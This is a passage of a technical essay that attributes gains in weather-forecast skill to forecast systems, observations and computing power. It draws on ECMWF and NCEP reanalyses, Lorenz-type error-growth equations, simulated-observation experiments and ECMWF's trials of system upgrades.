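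| Assumed x | Observations' gain, changed first | Observations' gain, changed second | Shapley average | Observations' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 14% |
| 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 29% |
| 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 43% |

At x = 0.55 the order makes no difference. A lower value would mean that the old system could not use the newer observations, which is plausible because a system from 1972 had no good way to assimilate most satellite data. A higher value would mean that better observations help a weak system more than a strong one, which is also plausible because a strong system can make up for gaps in the observations with better short forecasts. Bengtsson's figures alone don't show which effect was larger.

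The Shapley average divides the joint part of the gain by convention, so it doesn't show which input produced that part. The division also depends on the score used. On the logarithmic scale, the order stops mattering at x = 0.63 instead of 0.55. The Shapley average also requires much more data as the number of inputs grows. Separating computing power, observations and methods would require results for eight combinations, averaged over six orders.

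For more recent decades, the missing kind of forecast exists because the centers kept running some old systems on new observations. Glenn White of NOAA describes how NCEP kept applying its reanalysis system to current observations. NCEP plots monthly scores from 1984 onward for the five-day forecasts of this frozen system, its own operational model and ECMWF's operational model. ECMWF likewise ran ERA-Interim, a reanalysis that used a 2006 system, until August 2019.

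Even so, an old system running today cannot use all of today's observations. It has no software for instruments introduced after it was designed, and the older instruments it can read gradually fail. Hersbach, de Rosnay and colleagues (2018), in *Operational global reanalysis*, reported that the number of observations ERA-Interim could take in was falling. A comparison with such a system would therefore undervalue new observations, unless the software needed to read them is counted as part of the system.

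### The value of observations after 1980

NCEP and ECMWF had access to largely the same global observing network, but their reanalyses lead to different estimates of how much it improved in the 1980s. NCEP's 1995 system scored 0.70 with the observations of 1980 and 0.80 with those of 1990. By the same calculation as before, observations contributed 0.10 of the operational gain of 0.25, or 40%. ECMWF's newer system scored 0.80 with the observations of either year, so by this calculation the entire operational gain of 0.15 came from the system.

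The four scores for the newer systems also cover every combination of the two systems and the two years of observations. Suppose a forecaster moves from NCEP's 1995 system with the observations of 1980 to ECMWF's system with the observations of 1990. The score rises from 0.70 to 0.80. Changing either the system or the observations is enough to reach 0.80, and changing the other then adds nothing. Whichever changes first gets all the credit, so the Shapley average over the two orders gives each half.

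Bengtsson agreed with ECMWF's result and concluded that the improvement since 1979 came from the forecast system and from better use of observations. Satellites became more capable after 1979, but there were fewer weather balloons and fewer reports from merchant ships. Bengtsson also wrote that the NCEP forecasts showed much the same thing, which is hard to reconcile with the rise of 0.10 in the table.

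The timing of that rise is also odd. The largest expansion of the global network came in 1979, for an international experiment that combined satellites, balloons, aircraft and ocean buoys. Yet NCEP's 1995 system scored 0.70 for both 1972 and 1980, and its score rose only over the following decade, when, according to Bengtsson, there were no major changes to the network. Rounding, or weather that was easier to predict in 1990, could explain part of this.

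*The ERA-40 re-analysis* (Uppala and colleagues, 2005) offers another explanation. ERA-40 was ECMWF's next reanalysis, and it used a system from 2001 with observations from 1957 to 2002. Its forecasts improved less after 1979 than NCEP's did, especially in the southern hemisphere. Uppala and colleagues suggest that the newer system could extract more from the relatively poor observations of the early and mid-1980s. ERA-40 assimilated the radiation that satellites had measured, while NCEP's system used temperature profiles that others had derived from it. With the better method, the early observations were nearly as useful as the later ones, so the later ones improved the forecasts less.

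This fits the southern hemisphere well. ERA-40's five-day scores there were about 15 percentage points above NCEP's in the early 1980s and about 10 points above in the late 1990s. In the north, Uppala and colleagues describe a lead of about 10 points and don't mention it narrowing. In Bengtsson's table, which covers only the north, the two centers' newer systems are 10 points apart in 1980 and level in 1990. ERA-40 was a later system than the one in the table, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they give reason to doubt that better observations added a full 0.10 in the north during the 1980s.

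### Results by region and period

ERA-40's forecasts support Bengtsson's conclusion for the years after 1980. Uppala and colleagues found that these forecasts' scores did not increase in the Northern Hemisphere and increased somewhat in the Southern Hemisphere, while the operational forecasts improved strongly in both. They attribute most of the operational improvement to better data assimilation, better modeling and higher resolution, "supported by substantial increases in computer power".

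Observations may have improved more than the flat score suggests. Uppala and colleagues think that the loss of weather balloons may have hidden the benefit of better satellites and additional aircraft and buoys. ERA-40 also left out some of the newest satellite data and used a simpler assimilation method than 4D-Var, which is better suited to observations made at irregular times. The system also produced too much rain over the tropical oceans, and this worsened over the period. The resulting errors could have spread into other regions and held the scores down.

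Over longer periods, the relative contributions of the system and the observations depend heavily on the region. For Europe, North America and east Asia, ERA-40's forecasts from the late 1950s onward were roughly as good as ECMWF's operational forecasts of the early 1980s, or better. A newer system could make up for more than 20 years of progress in the observing network. Around Australia and New Zealand, ERA-40's forecasts were very poor until the observations of 1979 became available, and then gained about two days of range almost at once, largely because of satellites. We would therefore attribute nearly all of the improvement to the system if we studied the north after 1980, but most of it to observations if we studied Australia in the 1970s.

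Forecasts for the earliest decades are also hard to score. Researchers usually compare them with the reanalysis. Where there are few observations, the reanalysis stays close to the system's own short forecasts, so a forecast can share the reanalysis's errors and still score well. Uppala and colleagues therefore limited the full record to four regions that had weather balloons throughout.

### Computing power and late observations

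A rerun with a newer system also uses computing power that nobody had at the time. Bengtsson notes that the computing power available for ECMWF's forecasts grew about 4,000-fold between 1983 and 1998. Reanalyses do not use all of this, because a center has to process several decades of data and chooses a coarser grid to limit the computation. ERA-40 used a 2001 system with a grid spacing of 125 km, and its forecasts were only about as good as the operational ones of the late 1990s. In this respect, a reanalysis understates what the newest system can do. But the 125 km grid was still finer than the roughly 210 km grid that ECMWF used around 1980, so some of the improvement that a rerun attributes to the newer system comes from greater computing power.

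Comparing two reanalyses comes closer to isolating the effect of the methods. ERA-40 had the same grid spacing as the reanalysis of 1979 to 1993 that Bengtsson used, though with more vertical layers, and its one-day forecasts matched weather balloon measurements more closely. Until 1999, they also matched these measurements at least as well as the operational forecasts did, even though the operational system had a finer grid. Better methods could therefore make up for a coarser grid for several years. After 1999, the operational system had both 4D-Var and a finer grid, and its forecasts became more accurate than ERA-40's.

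A reanalysis can also use observations that would have arrived too late for a real forecast. ERA5, which replaced ERA-Interim, processes observations in 12-hour windows. Its noon analysis uses measurements made as late as 9 p.m., so a forecast that nominally starts at noon already contains information from the following nine hours. When Hersbach, de Rosnay and colleagues compared ERA5 with ECMWF's operational forecasts, they subtracted six hours from some of ERA5's scores to correct for this.

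### ERA5 and its successor

ERA5 allows a more recent test of the same kind. It uses the system ECMWF ran in 2016, while ERA-Interim used the 2006 system, so comparing their forecasts for the same dates shows what ten years of development achieved. Hersbach, Bell and colleagues (2020), in *The ERA5 global reanalysis*, report a gain of up to one day for forecasts of the 500 hPa height. This is close to the long-run rate of improvement in operational forecasts, and it agrees with the earlier finding that the system accounts for most of the recent progress. Hersbach and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to better starting conditions, with the better forecast model also contributing at longer lead times. Källén and Magnusson used equations of error growth to separate these two effects.

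The one-day gain is an upper estimate, and not all of it came from better methods. ERA-Interim's observation window for noon closed at 3 p.m., and ERA5 had six more hours of observations. If the same correction applies, the gain shrinks to about 18 hours. ERA5 also used some newer instruments and many older satellite records that specialists had reprocessed. It needed about 17 times the computation by the factor-of-eight rule, because its grid spacing was 31 km instead of 80 km, or nearly 40 times counting the increase from 60 to 137 vertical layers.

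ECMWF later extended ERA5 back to 1940, which extends the comparison to years with few observations. Hersbach (2023) writes in *ERA5 reanalysis now available from 1940* that ERA5 uses no observations from above the surface before the mid-1940s and no satellite data before 1970. According to Soci and colleagues (2024), in *The ERA5 global reanalysis from 1940 to 2022*, its picture of weather systems over the northern hemisphere is generally reliable from the early 1940s. Over the southern hemisphere, its early description is "mainly statistical". It shows weather typical of the place and season, without reliably reproducing what happened on a given day. Even an advanced system cannot produce a very good forecast from such a starting point.

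The number of observations is a poor guide to their value, though. ERA5 took in 17,000 a day for 1940 and 25 million a day for 2022. About 570,000 a day were available to it by the end of 1978, according to *The ERA5 global reanalysis: Preliminary extension to 1950* (2021), so the number rose about 44-fold between then and 2022. Yet ERA-40's forecast scores for the Northern Hemisphere showed no upward trend in the two decades after 1980, when much of this growth was under way. Many of the additional measurements covered air that the system could already estimate well.

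ECMWF has since prepared another reanalysis, ERA6, with eight more years of development and a 14 km grid. *Reanalysis methods at ECMWF* (Bell, 2026) reports that test forecasts for the northern hemisphere in the winter of 2019–20 were about 12 hours better than ERA5's. Bell describes this gain as in line with those of earlier generations of reanalysis, and names improvements to the forecast system and greater computing power as the largest drivers, but the tests don't separate the two.

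The preparations for ERA6 also show that the observations available for a past year can improve. Researchers have recovered old station reports and recalibrated satellite records, and for some important quantities ERA6 has more than twice as many reports as ERA5. *The ERA6 Reanalysis* (Bell, Hersbach and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that added measurements from an infrared instrument flown on the Nimbus-4 satellite in 1970, which ERA5 had not used. Short forecasts for June to August of that year then agreed about 5% better with balloon measurements of temperature and wind, and 7% better with surface pressure readings. Researchers who compared ERA6 with ERA5 for 1970 would credit this improvement to the newer system, although it depends on measurements made more than 50 years earlier.

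## Splitting forecast error with equations of error growth

Forecasting past weather again with a newer system shows the total improvement, but a newer system usually has both a better forecast model and better starting conditions. To separate their effects, meteorologists look at how forecast error grows with lead time. An error in the starting conditions is present from the beginning, and the atmosphere amplifies it. The forecast model adds its own error (model error) at every step, and that error grows too. If the two kinds of error shape the curve of error against lead time differently, meteorologists can estimate the size of each by fitting an equation to the curve.

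### Forecasts started a day apart

The method began with *Atmospheric predictability experiments with a large numerical model* (Lorenz, 1982). Lorenz made two comparisons using ECMWF's forecasts of the 500 hPa height for 100 days in the winter of 1980–81, at lead times from one to ten days.

The first measure was the actual forecast error, the root-mean-square difference between each forecast and the analysis for the same day. The second compared two forecasts for the same day, one of which had started a day later. For example, a forecast that starts on Sunday differs somewhat by Monday from Monday's analysis, which ECMWF uses to start the next forecast. Because the same model then runs forward from both states, model error adds no new difference between them, and their divergence shows how fast the model amplifies the initial difference. ECMWF had already made all these forecasts, so the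 experiment needed no new computer runs.

The two states initially differed by 25 m, and this difference doubled in about 3.5 days. Real forecast errors of the same size grew roughly twice as fast. Lorenz treated the extra growth as the most that a better model could remove.

Neither kind of difference can grow forever. Once two forecasts have nothing in common, they differ by about as much as two weather maps chosen at random. Lorenz therefore assumed that the root-mean-square difference e follows

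de/dt = ke(1 − e/e_max)

A small difference grows exponentially at the rate k, and growth stops at e_max. In the best fit, e_max was 110 m and k was 0.29 per day, so very small errors would double in ln 2/0.29 = 2.4 days.

He then corrected the forecasts to have the right average and variability, and scored only the northern hemisphere, where observations were more plentiful. The doubling time fell to 1.85 days, and the real error now grew only about a third faster than the difference between forecasts. He estimated that if the model were perfect from the second day onward, ten-day forecasts could become as good as the seven-day forecasts of the time, and that halving the one-day error would extend that range by another two days.

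On these figures, a better model after the first day could not account for all the improvement in forecasts since then. By 2020, a seven-day forecast was as accurate as a three-day forecast had been in 1980. The 1980 forecast's error had grown for two days after day one. With a perfect model, the same growth would have taken up to about three days, which explains at most one day of the four-day gain. The rest required a smaller one-day error, and that error did fall. It was 25 m over the whole globe in Lorenz's data, and *Horizontal resolution impact on short- and long-range forecast error* (Buizza, 2010) reports 10.6 m over the northern hemisphere in the winter of 2007–08. But a one-day error already includes a day of model error, so Lorenz's comparison of the first day with later ones does not quite separate the effect of the starting conditions from that of the model.

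The doubling time also depends on the model. Lorenz warned that more realistic models might amplify errors faster, and later models did. For the winter of 2000–01, Buizza cites doubling times of 1.14 days at day one and 1.42 days at day two. While errors are small, halving the starting error lets a forecast run one doubling time longer before it reaches the same error, so the same improvement in starting conditions adds fewer days in a model that amplifies errors faster.

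### Adding model error to the equation

To estimate model error directly, the meteorologist Cecil Leith used an equation with a constant source of new error in 1978. Dalcher and Kalnay combined it with Lorenz's limit in 1987:

dE/dt = (aE + S)(1 − E/Emax)

Here E is the error variance, aE is the growth of error that already exists, S is the variance that model error adds each day, and the last factor slows the growth as E approaches its limit Emax. The time needed for the error to grow from its starting value E₀ to E is

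t = ln[(aE + S)(Emax − E₀) / ((aE₀ + S)(Emax − E))] / (a + S/Emax)

Suppose a is 0.55 per day, the starting error is 10 m (E₀ = 100 m²) and the limit is 120 m (Emax = 14,400 m²). The table shows how many days E takes to reach three-quarters of its limit, for two levels of model error and two starting variances.

| Model error added per day | E₀ = 100 m² | E₀ = 50 m² |
|---|---|---|
| S = (18 m)² | 7.31 days | 7.45 days |
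| S = (12 m)² | 8.57 days | 8.84 days |

Reducing model error gains about 1.3 days, slightly more than ECMWF's forecasts gained between 1979 and 1993. Halving the starting variance gains 0.14 days with the old model and 0.27 with the new one, about twice as much. As with the reruns of old weather, the credit each change gets depends on which comes first.

This is because early in the forecast, model error has the same effect as adding S/a to the starting variance. With the old model, S/a is 589 m², equivalent to a starting error of 24 m and much larger than the real starting variance of 100 m². With the new model, S/a is 262 m², so halving the starting variance removes a larger share of the total.

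The shares also depend on lead time. For a given model, better starting conditions delay the whole error curve by 0.14 days, so the gain is the same at every threshold. The gain from a better model grows during the forecast, from 0.7 days when E reaches 5% of its limit to 1.1 days at 25% and 1.3 days at 75%. Researchers who study short forecasts will therefore tend to give starting conditions a larger share than those who study long ones.

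Many later studies apply the same equation to the root-mean-square error instead of the variance, so their growth rates are easy to confuse. Small errors grow half as fast in root-mean-square terms, so a rate of 0.55 per day for the variance means the root-mean-square error doubles in 2.5 days. Buizza compares Dalcher and Kalnay's growth rate of 0.43 per day with Lorenz's results and describes the doubling time as slightly shorter than Lorenz's 1.85 days. But Dalcher and Kalnay fitted variances, according to *Scale-dependent estimates of the growth of forecast uncertainties in a global prediction* (2017), which would make the comparable doubling time about 3.2 days.

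### ECMWF's forecasts from 1987 to 2011

Magnusson and Källén used these equations in 2013 to explain the improvement in ECMWF's forecasts. Their data were yearly averages of the error in 500 hPa height north of 20°N for 25 years from 1987. They added forecasts from the ERA-Interim reanalysis to estimate how much observations contributed.

Two accounts of the result differ. In a conference abstract from the same year, Källén and Magnusson attribute the gains mainly to model improvements, "together with a large contribution from the initial conditions around year 2000", and to a lesser extent to observations. Magnusson (2019) summarizes the published study as finding that the model and the starting conditions contributed similar amounts. That paper places the fastest improvement between 1995 and 2005, when ECMWF introduced variational assimilation, which mainly improves the starting conditions.

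A later analysis of the same data helps to compare the two. Bednář and Kantz (2024), in *Analysis of model error in forecast errors of extended atmospheric Lorenz 05*, fitted the root-mean-square version of the equation to each year, with the growth rate held at 0.35 per day. The error that the model added fell about 40%, from 5.6 m per day in 1987 to 3.4 m per day in 2011, and the starting error fell from about 16 m to 6 m. With these values and an assumed limit of 110 m, the equation gives the following times for the error to reach half its limit.

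| Model error added per day | Starting error 16 m | Starting error 6 m |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 m | 3.3 days | 4.5 days |
| 3.4 m | 3.8 days | 5.4 days |

The total gain is 2.1 days in 24 years, close to the usual rate of a day per decade. Better starting conditions contribute 1.2 or 1.6 days, depending on which improvement is counted first, and the better model contributes 0.9 or 0.5. At a higher threshold of 90 m, the model's contribution rises to between 0.8 and 1.1 days, while that of the starting conditions stays the same. On these numbers, the two contributions are similar at long lead times, and the starting conditions contribute more at shorter ones.

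This fits the 2019 summary better than a ranking with the model first does. The abstract is loosely worded and could mean that the two together made the main contribution. Or its ranking may count the model's help with data assimilation as part of the model's contribution, while the equation counts that help under starting conditions.

The values for the starting error are approximate. Bednář and Kantz use the difference between ECMWF's operational analysis and the ERA-Interim analysis, which leaves out any error the two share. Their figure for 2011 is still close to Buizza's estimate of about 5 m for the analysis error in winter 2007–08.

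Källén and Magnusson also found that how much successive forecasts for the same day differ, which forecasters call jumpiness, depends mainly on the starting error. A center that judged its progress by how consistent its forecasts were would therefore miss much of the improvement in its model.

### Experiments in a simulated world

Nobody knows the true starting error of a real weather forecast, so the fitted values are hard to check. Privé and Errico (2013), in *The role of model and initial condition error in numerical weather forecasting*, avoided this problem by replacing the real atmosphere with a long run of ECMWF's model. They calculated what balloons, satellites and other instruments would have measured in the simulation, and fed those measurements into NASA's data assimilation system and forecast model. Because they knew the simulated weather exactly, they could calculate the forecast's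 error at every moment, including the start.

They ran three experiments in this world, with 29 forecasts in each. The control had a realistic observing network with realistic measurement errors. The second had the same network without the errors. The third had an almost ideal network, with an error-free balloon sounding at every other latitude and longitude of the grid. Two further experiments, one with measurement errors and one without, used NASA's own model to create the simulated world, so the forecasts had no model error.

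Outside the tropics, the ideal network cut analysis error by 50 to 60% and added about a day to the range of forecasts. Removing model error added about two days. In the tropics, the ideal network added two to three days and a perfect model added more than three. Privé and Errico concluded that model error was the main source of error in forecasts several days ahead, and that better starting conditions alone could add at most 24 to 36 hours.

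However, the perfect model also improved data assimilation, so the two-day gain does not measure the forecast model's contribution alone. With a realistic network and no measurement errors, the perfect model brought the analysis errors in temperature and wind outside the tropics close to those from the ideal network. The ideal network alone gained about one day, so better starting conditions could account for roughly half of the two-day gain.

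The experiments also confirm the equation's prediction that a better start helps more when the model is better. Removing the measurement errors gained about 12 hours with a perfect model, but made almost no difference after the first day when the model had errors.

The equation worked less well for measuring model error. When Privé and Errico fitted Leith's version to their results, the fit was poor and gave no useful estimate. With the ideal network, the error grew very fast for the first 24 to 36 hours and then slowed. The forecasts started close to the true state of the simulated world, but that state was unusual for NASA's model, which quickly moved toward its own typical weather. With the realistic network, the analysis already contained some of the model's usual errors, which left less room for rapid early growth. Model error therefore did not add a constant amount each day, and its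 early growth depended on how accurate the starting conditions were.

These effects may differ in size at other centers. Model error in these experiments was the difference between NASA's model and a 2005 version of ECMWF's, not between a model and the real atmosphere. The experiments without model error also used a newer list of satellites, although Privé and Errico expected this to make little difference. The failed fit is more troubling because the errors in this case were known exactly.

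### What the constant term measures

Researchers disagree about what S represents. Leith intended it as model error. Buizza describes it as representing the effect of analysis errors on short forecasts. Others have used it for errors that start in small, fast processes such as rain clouds and spread to larger scales. These errors would occur even with a perfect model.

Simmons and Hollingsworth also doubted that the constant term had to represent model error. According to *Scale-dependent estimates of the growth of forecast uncertainties in a global prediction*, they argued that errors in the analysis can grow faster during the first day or two than later. An equation with a single growth rate cannot reproduce this, so the extra early growth ends up in the constant term when the equation is fitted.

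*Interpreting Forecast Error Growth and Saturation Curves* (2015) takes the objection further. In a system with many interacting parts, errors in a perfect model need not grow exponentially at first, although the usual split assumes they do. The small-scale processes that a model leaves out can act on the larger scales like random noise, and a perfect model can then produce every shape of error curve found in practice. If so, we cannot tell from the shape of the curve which part of the error came from the model.

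Even the choice between variance and root-mean-square error can create an apparent model error. Suppose that forecasts from a perfect model diverge exactly as Lorenz's equation describes, with a doubling time of 2.4 days and a limit of 110 m. In terms of the variance, his equation becomes

dE/dt = [2kE / (1 + √(E/Emax))] × (1 − E/Emax)

Dalcher and Kalnay's equation has the straight line aE + S in place of the first bracket here. The bracket is zero when E is zero, and its slope decreases as E grows. A straight line through its values at errors of 25 m and 80 m gives S = (9.7 m)² per day, even though the model has no error. That is about two-thirds of the lower value of S in the earlier example.

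In ECMWF's forecasts, the constant term does not come from model error alone. Bednář and Kantz also fitted their equation to the differences between forecasts started a day apart, where model error should play no part. The constant term was still about 2.8 m per day throughout 1987–2011. For the real forecast errors, it fell from 5.6 to 3.4 m per day over the same period. If model error and the other contribution simply add, which is a crude assumption, the part due to model error fell from 2.8 to 0.6 m per day, a reduction of nearly 80% instead of 40%. The decline in model error looks secure, but its size depends on how the constant term is interpreted.

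Bednář and Kantz propose using growth rates to detect model error. They fit one equation, without a limit on error, to the early part of the error curve and another to the whole curve. In their simulations with model error, the early growth rate is lower than the whole-curve rate. When only starting errors grow, the early rate is equal or higher. ECMWF's real errors follow the first pattern, with an early rate of 0.25 per day and a whole-curve rate of 0.35 per day. The differences between forecasts started a day apart follow the second. This is evidence that the real errors include model error, but it doesn't show how much.

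The early growth rate of the differences between forecasts also rose over the 25 years. Finer grids let a model simulate smaller weather features, whose errors grow quickly. A finer grid can therefore make a model more accurate but also more sensitive to errors in its starting conditions, as Lorenz had feared.

### Orrell's drift

In 2001, Orrell and colleagues proposed another way to measure model error, which does not require fitting a curve. As Bednář and Kantz describe it, a researcher starts the model from the real state of the atmosphere, runs it for one short step and records the size and direction of the error. The researcher repeats this from each successive real state and adds up the errors, taking their directions into account. Orrell called the sum the drift. Because each step starts from the real state, the drift does not include the amplification of earlier errors.

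Model errors that change direction from step to step partly cancel, so the drift grows more slowly than in proportion to time. Much as in a random walk, its variance grows in proportion to time, which is what a constant S means in Dalcher and Kalnay's equation. The variance form therefore suits these errors, while the root-mean-square form with a constant term suits errors that keep the same direction.

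The drift can make model error look very important. Bednář and Kantz tested it with a simplified atmosphere that Lorenz designed, which has 360 values around a circle of latitude. Their "real" atmosphere had large weather features and others about 100 times smaller, while the forecast model had only the large ones. Even with perfect starting conditions, the forecast error reached a quarter of its limit in 4 days, compared with 13 days for a perfect model with a tiny starting error. Adding a realistic starting error to the imperfect model made little further difference. The drift closely followed the forecast error at first, but then the amplification of earlier errors became the main source of error.

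These results support the case for large model error, but the simplified model probably overstates it. It replaced the missing features with a constant average, while the parameterizations in a real weather model respond to the conditions in each grid cell. The drift is also harder to measure for real weather because nobody knows the exact state of the atmosphere. Each step has to start from one analysis and be compared with another, so errors in the analyses enter the sum as model error.

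Bednar and Kantz (2026), in *Analysis of Forecast Error Growth in Atmospheric Multiscale Lorenz Systems*, treat each addition to the drift as a new starting error, which then grows like any other. This explains how the errors combine and why they are hard to separate afterward. Once an error has entered the forecast, the atmosphere amplifies it in the same way whether it came from the model or from the analysis. Privé and Errico make the same point with a short derivation. Model error has a distinctive effect only early in the forecast, while it is still accumulating, which is also when errors in the analysis make forecast error hardest to measure.

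### How much error a better model could still remove

A cleaner test is to change only the model. Buizza ran one version of ECMWF's model at six resolutions, with grid spacings from 210 km to 25 km, for 90 days in the winter of 2007–08. All runs started from the same high-resolution analysis, so differences in the starting conditions played little part. The finest grid needed more than 300 times the computing time of the coarsest. It made a large difference to forecasts up to about three days ahead, a smaller one at seven days, and no detectable difference at long range. Near the limit, errors can hardly grow any further, so differences between models disappear.

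Buizza also scored the forecasts against the high-resolution model's own runs, treating them as the real weather. The error of the finest-grid forecasts reached 95% of its limit after 15.2 days against real weather, and only about one day later against the model's runs. By this measure, ECMWF's model was already fairly close to the best that its own error growth would allow. But a more realistic model might amplify errors faster, and they would then reach their limit sooner.

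Privé and Errico accordingly expected better models to bring the larger future gains. Craig and Selz, in *Predictability constraints on medium-range weather prediction*, see the most potential in data assimilation, and estimate that forecasts could gain about one more week before they reach the limit of predictability. The two views concern different systems. If model error has fallen as much as ECMWF's record suggests, errors in the starting conditions would now make up a larger share of the remaining error.

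Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, found a much larger effect of starting conditions. They adjusted the starting conditions for GraphCast, a machine-learned weather model, to improve its forecasts for 2020. The average error at ten days fell by 86% compared with forecasts started from a reanalysis. The adjustment requires knowing the weather that followed, so forecasters couldn't make it in advance. The adjusted conditions may also compensate for errors in GraphCast itself, so the original conditions weren't necessarily responsible for 86% of the error.

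Meteorologists still use Lorenz's method. Magnusson (2026), in *Perspective Paper on Lorenz (1982)*, applies it to recent ECMWF forecasts and discusses machine-learned models with the same equation. But Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-based weather prediction models simulate the butterfly effect?*, found that none of the machine-learned models they tested reproduced the rapid growth of tiny errors in a physically consistent way. In some, small errors did not grow faster at first, and in others they did so only because of numerical noise. How quickly two machine-learned forecasts started a day apart diverge is therefore a poor guide to how fast the real atmosphere amplifies errors, even when the forecasts are accurate.

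## Trials of each upgrade before it goes into use

Equations of error growth leave some doubt about what each term measures. Forecasting centers also test every upgrade more directly before they adopt it. They run the old and new systems for the same dates, with the same observations available to both, and compare the scores. Both systems forecast the same weather, so a consistent difference in accuracy comes from the upgrade.

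Simmons and Hollingsworth describe how ECMWF ran these trials around 2000. Researchers first tested each change alone, and sometimes together with a few others. They then merged several changes into a new version of the forecast system, called a cycle, and ran it in parallel with the existing one for several weeks or months. The new cycle usually went into daily use as soon as the trial ended.

Trials measure an upgrade's effect on short forecasts much more reliably than its effect on long ones. Simmons and Hollingsworth warn that the measured benefit to forecasts several days ahead can differ greatly from one month to the next, especially for small regions, and may depend on the season. Several days into a forecast, the atmosphere has amplified small differences so much that which of two similar systems does better on a given day is often a matter of luck.

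### Adding up the gains of 1997 to 2000

Simmons and Hollingsworth collected trial results for nine cycles that ECMWF adopted between November 1997 and November 2000. The table shows how much each cycle reduced the root-mean-square error of one-day forecasts of the 500 hPa height outside the tropics.

| Adopted | Main changes | Gain in the north (m) | Gain in the south (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1997 | 4D-Var replaces a simpler assimilation method | 0.5 | 1.8 |
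| May 1999 | Direct use of microwave radiation measured by satellites | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| October 1999 | Thinner layers near the ground; better clouds, convection and mountains; new error statistics for 4D-Var; corrected humidity observations | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| June 2000 | New error variances, more satellite data, better land surface | 0.6 | 1.9 |
| September 2000 | 4D-Var works in 12-hour instead of 6-hour cycles | 0.4 | 0.7 |
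| November 2000 | Finer grid for the forecast model and for 4D-Var | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Three other cycles | Various | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Total | | 4.7 | 9.1 |

Simmons and Hollingsworth then compared the trial gains with the errors of the forecasts that ECMWF issued. Between the year to August 1997 and the year to August 2001, the one-day error fell by 4.3 m in the northern hemisphere (from 13.4 to 9.1 m) and by 9.0 m in the southern (from 19.7 to 10.7 m). The last two cycles came into use during the final year, so that year's average reflects only part of their effect. Allowing for this, the trial gains imply a drop of about 4.5 m in the north and 8.9 m in the south. Simmons and Hollingsworth concluded that the improvement came overwhelmingly from changes to the forecasting system, not from a run of weather that was easier to forecast.

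The October 1999 cycle produced the largest gain, about a third of the total in the north and a quarter in the south. But it combined a finer vertical grid, better physics, better assimilation and corrected observations, and the published figures do not separate their effects. The finer grid of November 2000, the clearest case of using more computing power, accounts for 17% of the total in the north and 8% in the south. The change to 4D-Var accounts for 11% in the north and 20% in the south.

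These percentages depend on the order in which ECMWF adopted the changes. Each trial compared a new cycle with roughly the system it was about to replace. If e₀ is the error before the first upgrade and e₉ the error after the ninth, the trial gains add up to

(e₀ − e₁) + (e₁ − e₂) + … + (e₈ − e₉) = e₀ − e₉

The intermediate errors cancel in the sum, so it has to match the total improvement if the weather during the trials was typical, however strongly the upgrades depend on one another. (When tests remove one component at a time from a finished system, as many AI ablations do, the effects need not add up to the total.) The close agreement therefore confirms that a trial of a few months predicts the gain in daily use. It does not show that 4D-Var would still have gained 1.8 m in the south if ECMWF had introduced it after the additional satellite data instead of before.

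The trials and the yearly figures may also share an error, which comparing them wouldn't reveal. Both score each forecast against the analysis from its own system, so a cycle that pulls the analysis toward the short forecast would look better in both. Simmons and Hollingsworth therefore also compared three- to five-day forecasts with weather balloon measurements. By this measure, errors in the southern hemisphere had also fallen a lot, so most of the improvement was probably real.

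For longer forecasts, the yearly scores matched the trial results less closely. In the year to August 1999, ECMWF's five- and seven-day forecasts for the northern hemisphere were relatively poor, although 4D-Var and three later cycles had all reduced one-day errors there in trials. Britain's Met Office had a similar dip that year, which suggests that the weather was the cause. Simmons and Hollingsworth point to an unusually strong flow across the Atlantic in the winter of 1999, which amplified errors arriving from the Pacific. In the winter of 2000–01, the large-scale flow varied unusually little, which probably kept errors small.

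### The flat scores after 2009

A longer discrepancy began at the end of 2009. The anomaly correlation of ECMWF's northern hemisphere forecasts did not rise for more than three years, while trials of new cycles kept showing gains. Thorpe and colleagues (2013), in *An evaluation of recent performance of ECMWF's forecasts*, examined whether the weather or the score itself could explain this.

Forecasts from ERA-Interim, a reanalysis that uses a fixed 2006 system, help separate the effect of the weather from that of upgrades. Its six-day scores were also exceptionally high between mid-2009 and mid-2011, and then dropped. In the winters of 2009–10 and 2010–11, pressure was often high over the Arctic and low farther south, a pattern that tends to come with high anomaly correlations. ECMWF's scores were therefore unusually high when the flat period began. They then stayed flat while ECMWF's lead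 over ERA-Interim grew, as we would expect if real improvements were offsetting a return to less predictable weather.

The way ECMWF plotted the scores contributed a little. Each point was an average over 12 months centered on the date shown, so the finer grid ECMWF introduced in January 2010 raised the curve in the second half of 2009. This made the rise before the pause look steeper.

The same comparison gives a rough split between the contributions of the forecast system and the observations. From 2001 onward, the operational score rose by about 7.5 percentage points per decade. ERA-Interim's rose by about 1.5, which Thorpe and colleagues attribute mostly to better observations. The forecast system would then account for about 80% of the improvement. Observations could account for more than the remaining 20%, since ERA-Interim had no software to process data from the newest instruments.

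Thorpe and colleagues also found that the anomaly correlation can rise or fall without any change in the size of the errors. The correlation depends on both the mean squared error and what they call the activity, which is the root-mean-square departure from the seasonal average. With a root-mean-square error of 53 m and an activity of 94 m, roughly the values for six-day forecasts at the time, the correlation is 1 − 53² / (2 × 94²) = 0.84. If the activity rises to 100 m and the error stays the same, the correlation rises to 0.86. ECMWF would normally need about two and a half years of development for a gain of that size.

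Activity was unusually high from mid-2009 to mid-2011 and then fell quickly. The root-mean-square error fell at the same time, and the two changes largely canceled in the anomaly correlation. Taken alone, the root-mean-square error declined through most of the period, except perhaps the last six months. Because this error measure favors overly smooth forecasts, Thorpe and colleagues also checked the activity of the forecasts and found it only slightly lower than that of the analyses.

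They concluded that the pause was probably not real, and the record low error of 2025 confirms that forecasts had not reached their limit in 2009. A few years of a single headline score are not enough to tell whether progress has slowed, unless forecasts from an unchanged system are used to measure how much the weather affected the score.

### A numerical method expressed as computing power

Some upgrades reduce the computation a forecast needs instead of making it more accurate. We can express their value as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which an upgrade cuts the computation needed for the same performance. A well-documented example is the semi-Lagrangian scheme, which ECMWF adopted in 1991 to calculate how the wind carries heat, moisture and momentum.

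The older method calculated the flow at fixed grid points and needed short time steps to remain stable. The semi-Lagrangian scheme works backward from each grid point, as Diamantakis explains in *The semi-Lagrangian technique in atmospheric modelling*. It estimates where the air arriving at that point was when the step began and uses the values from that place. The calculation remains stable even when the air crosses several cells in one step, so the steps can be much longer.

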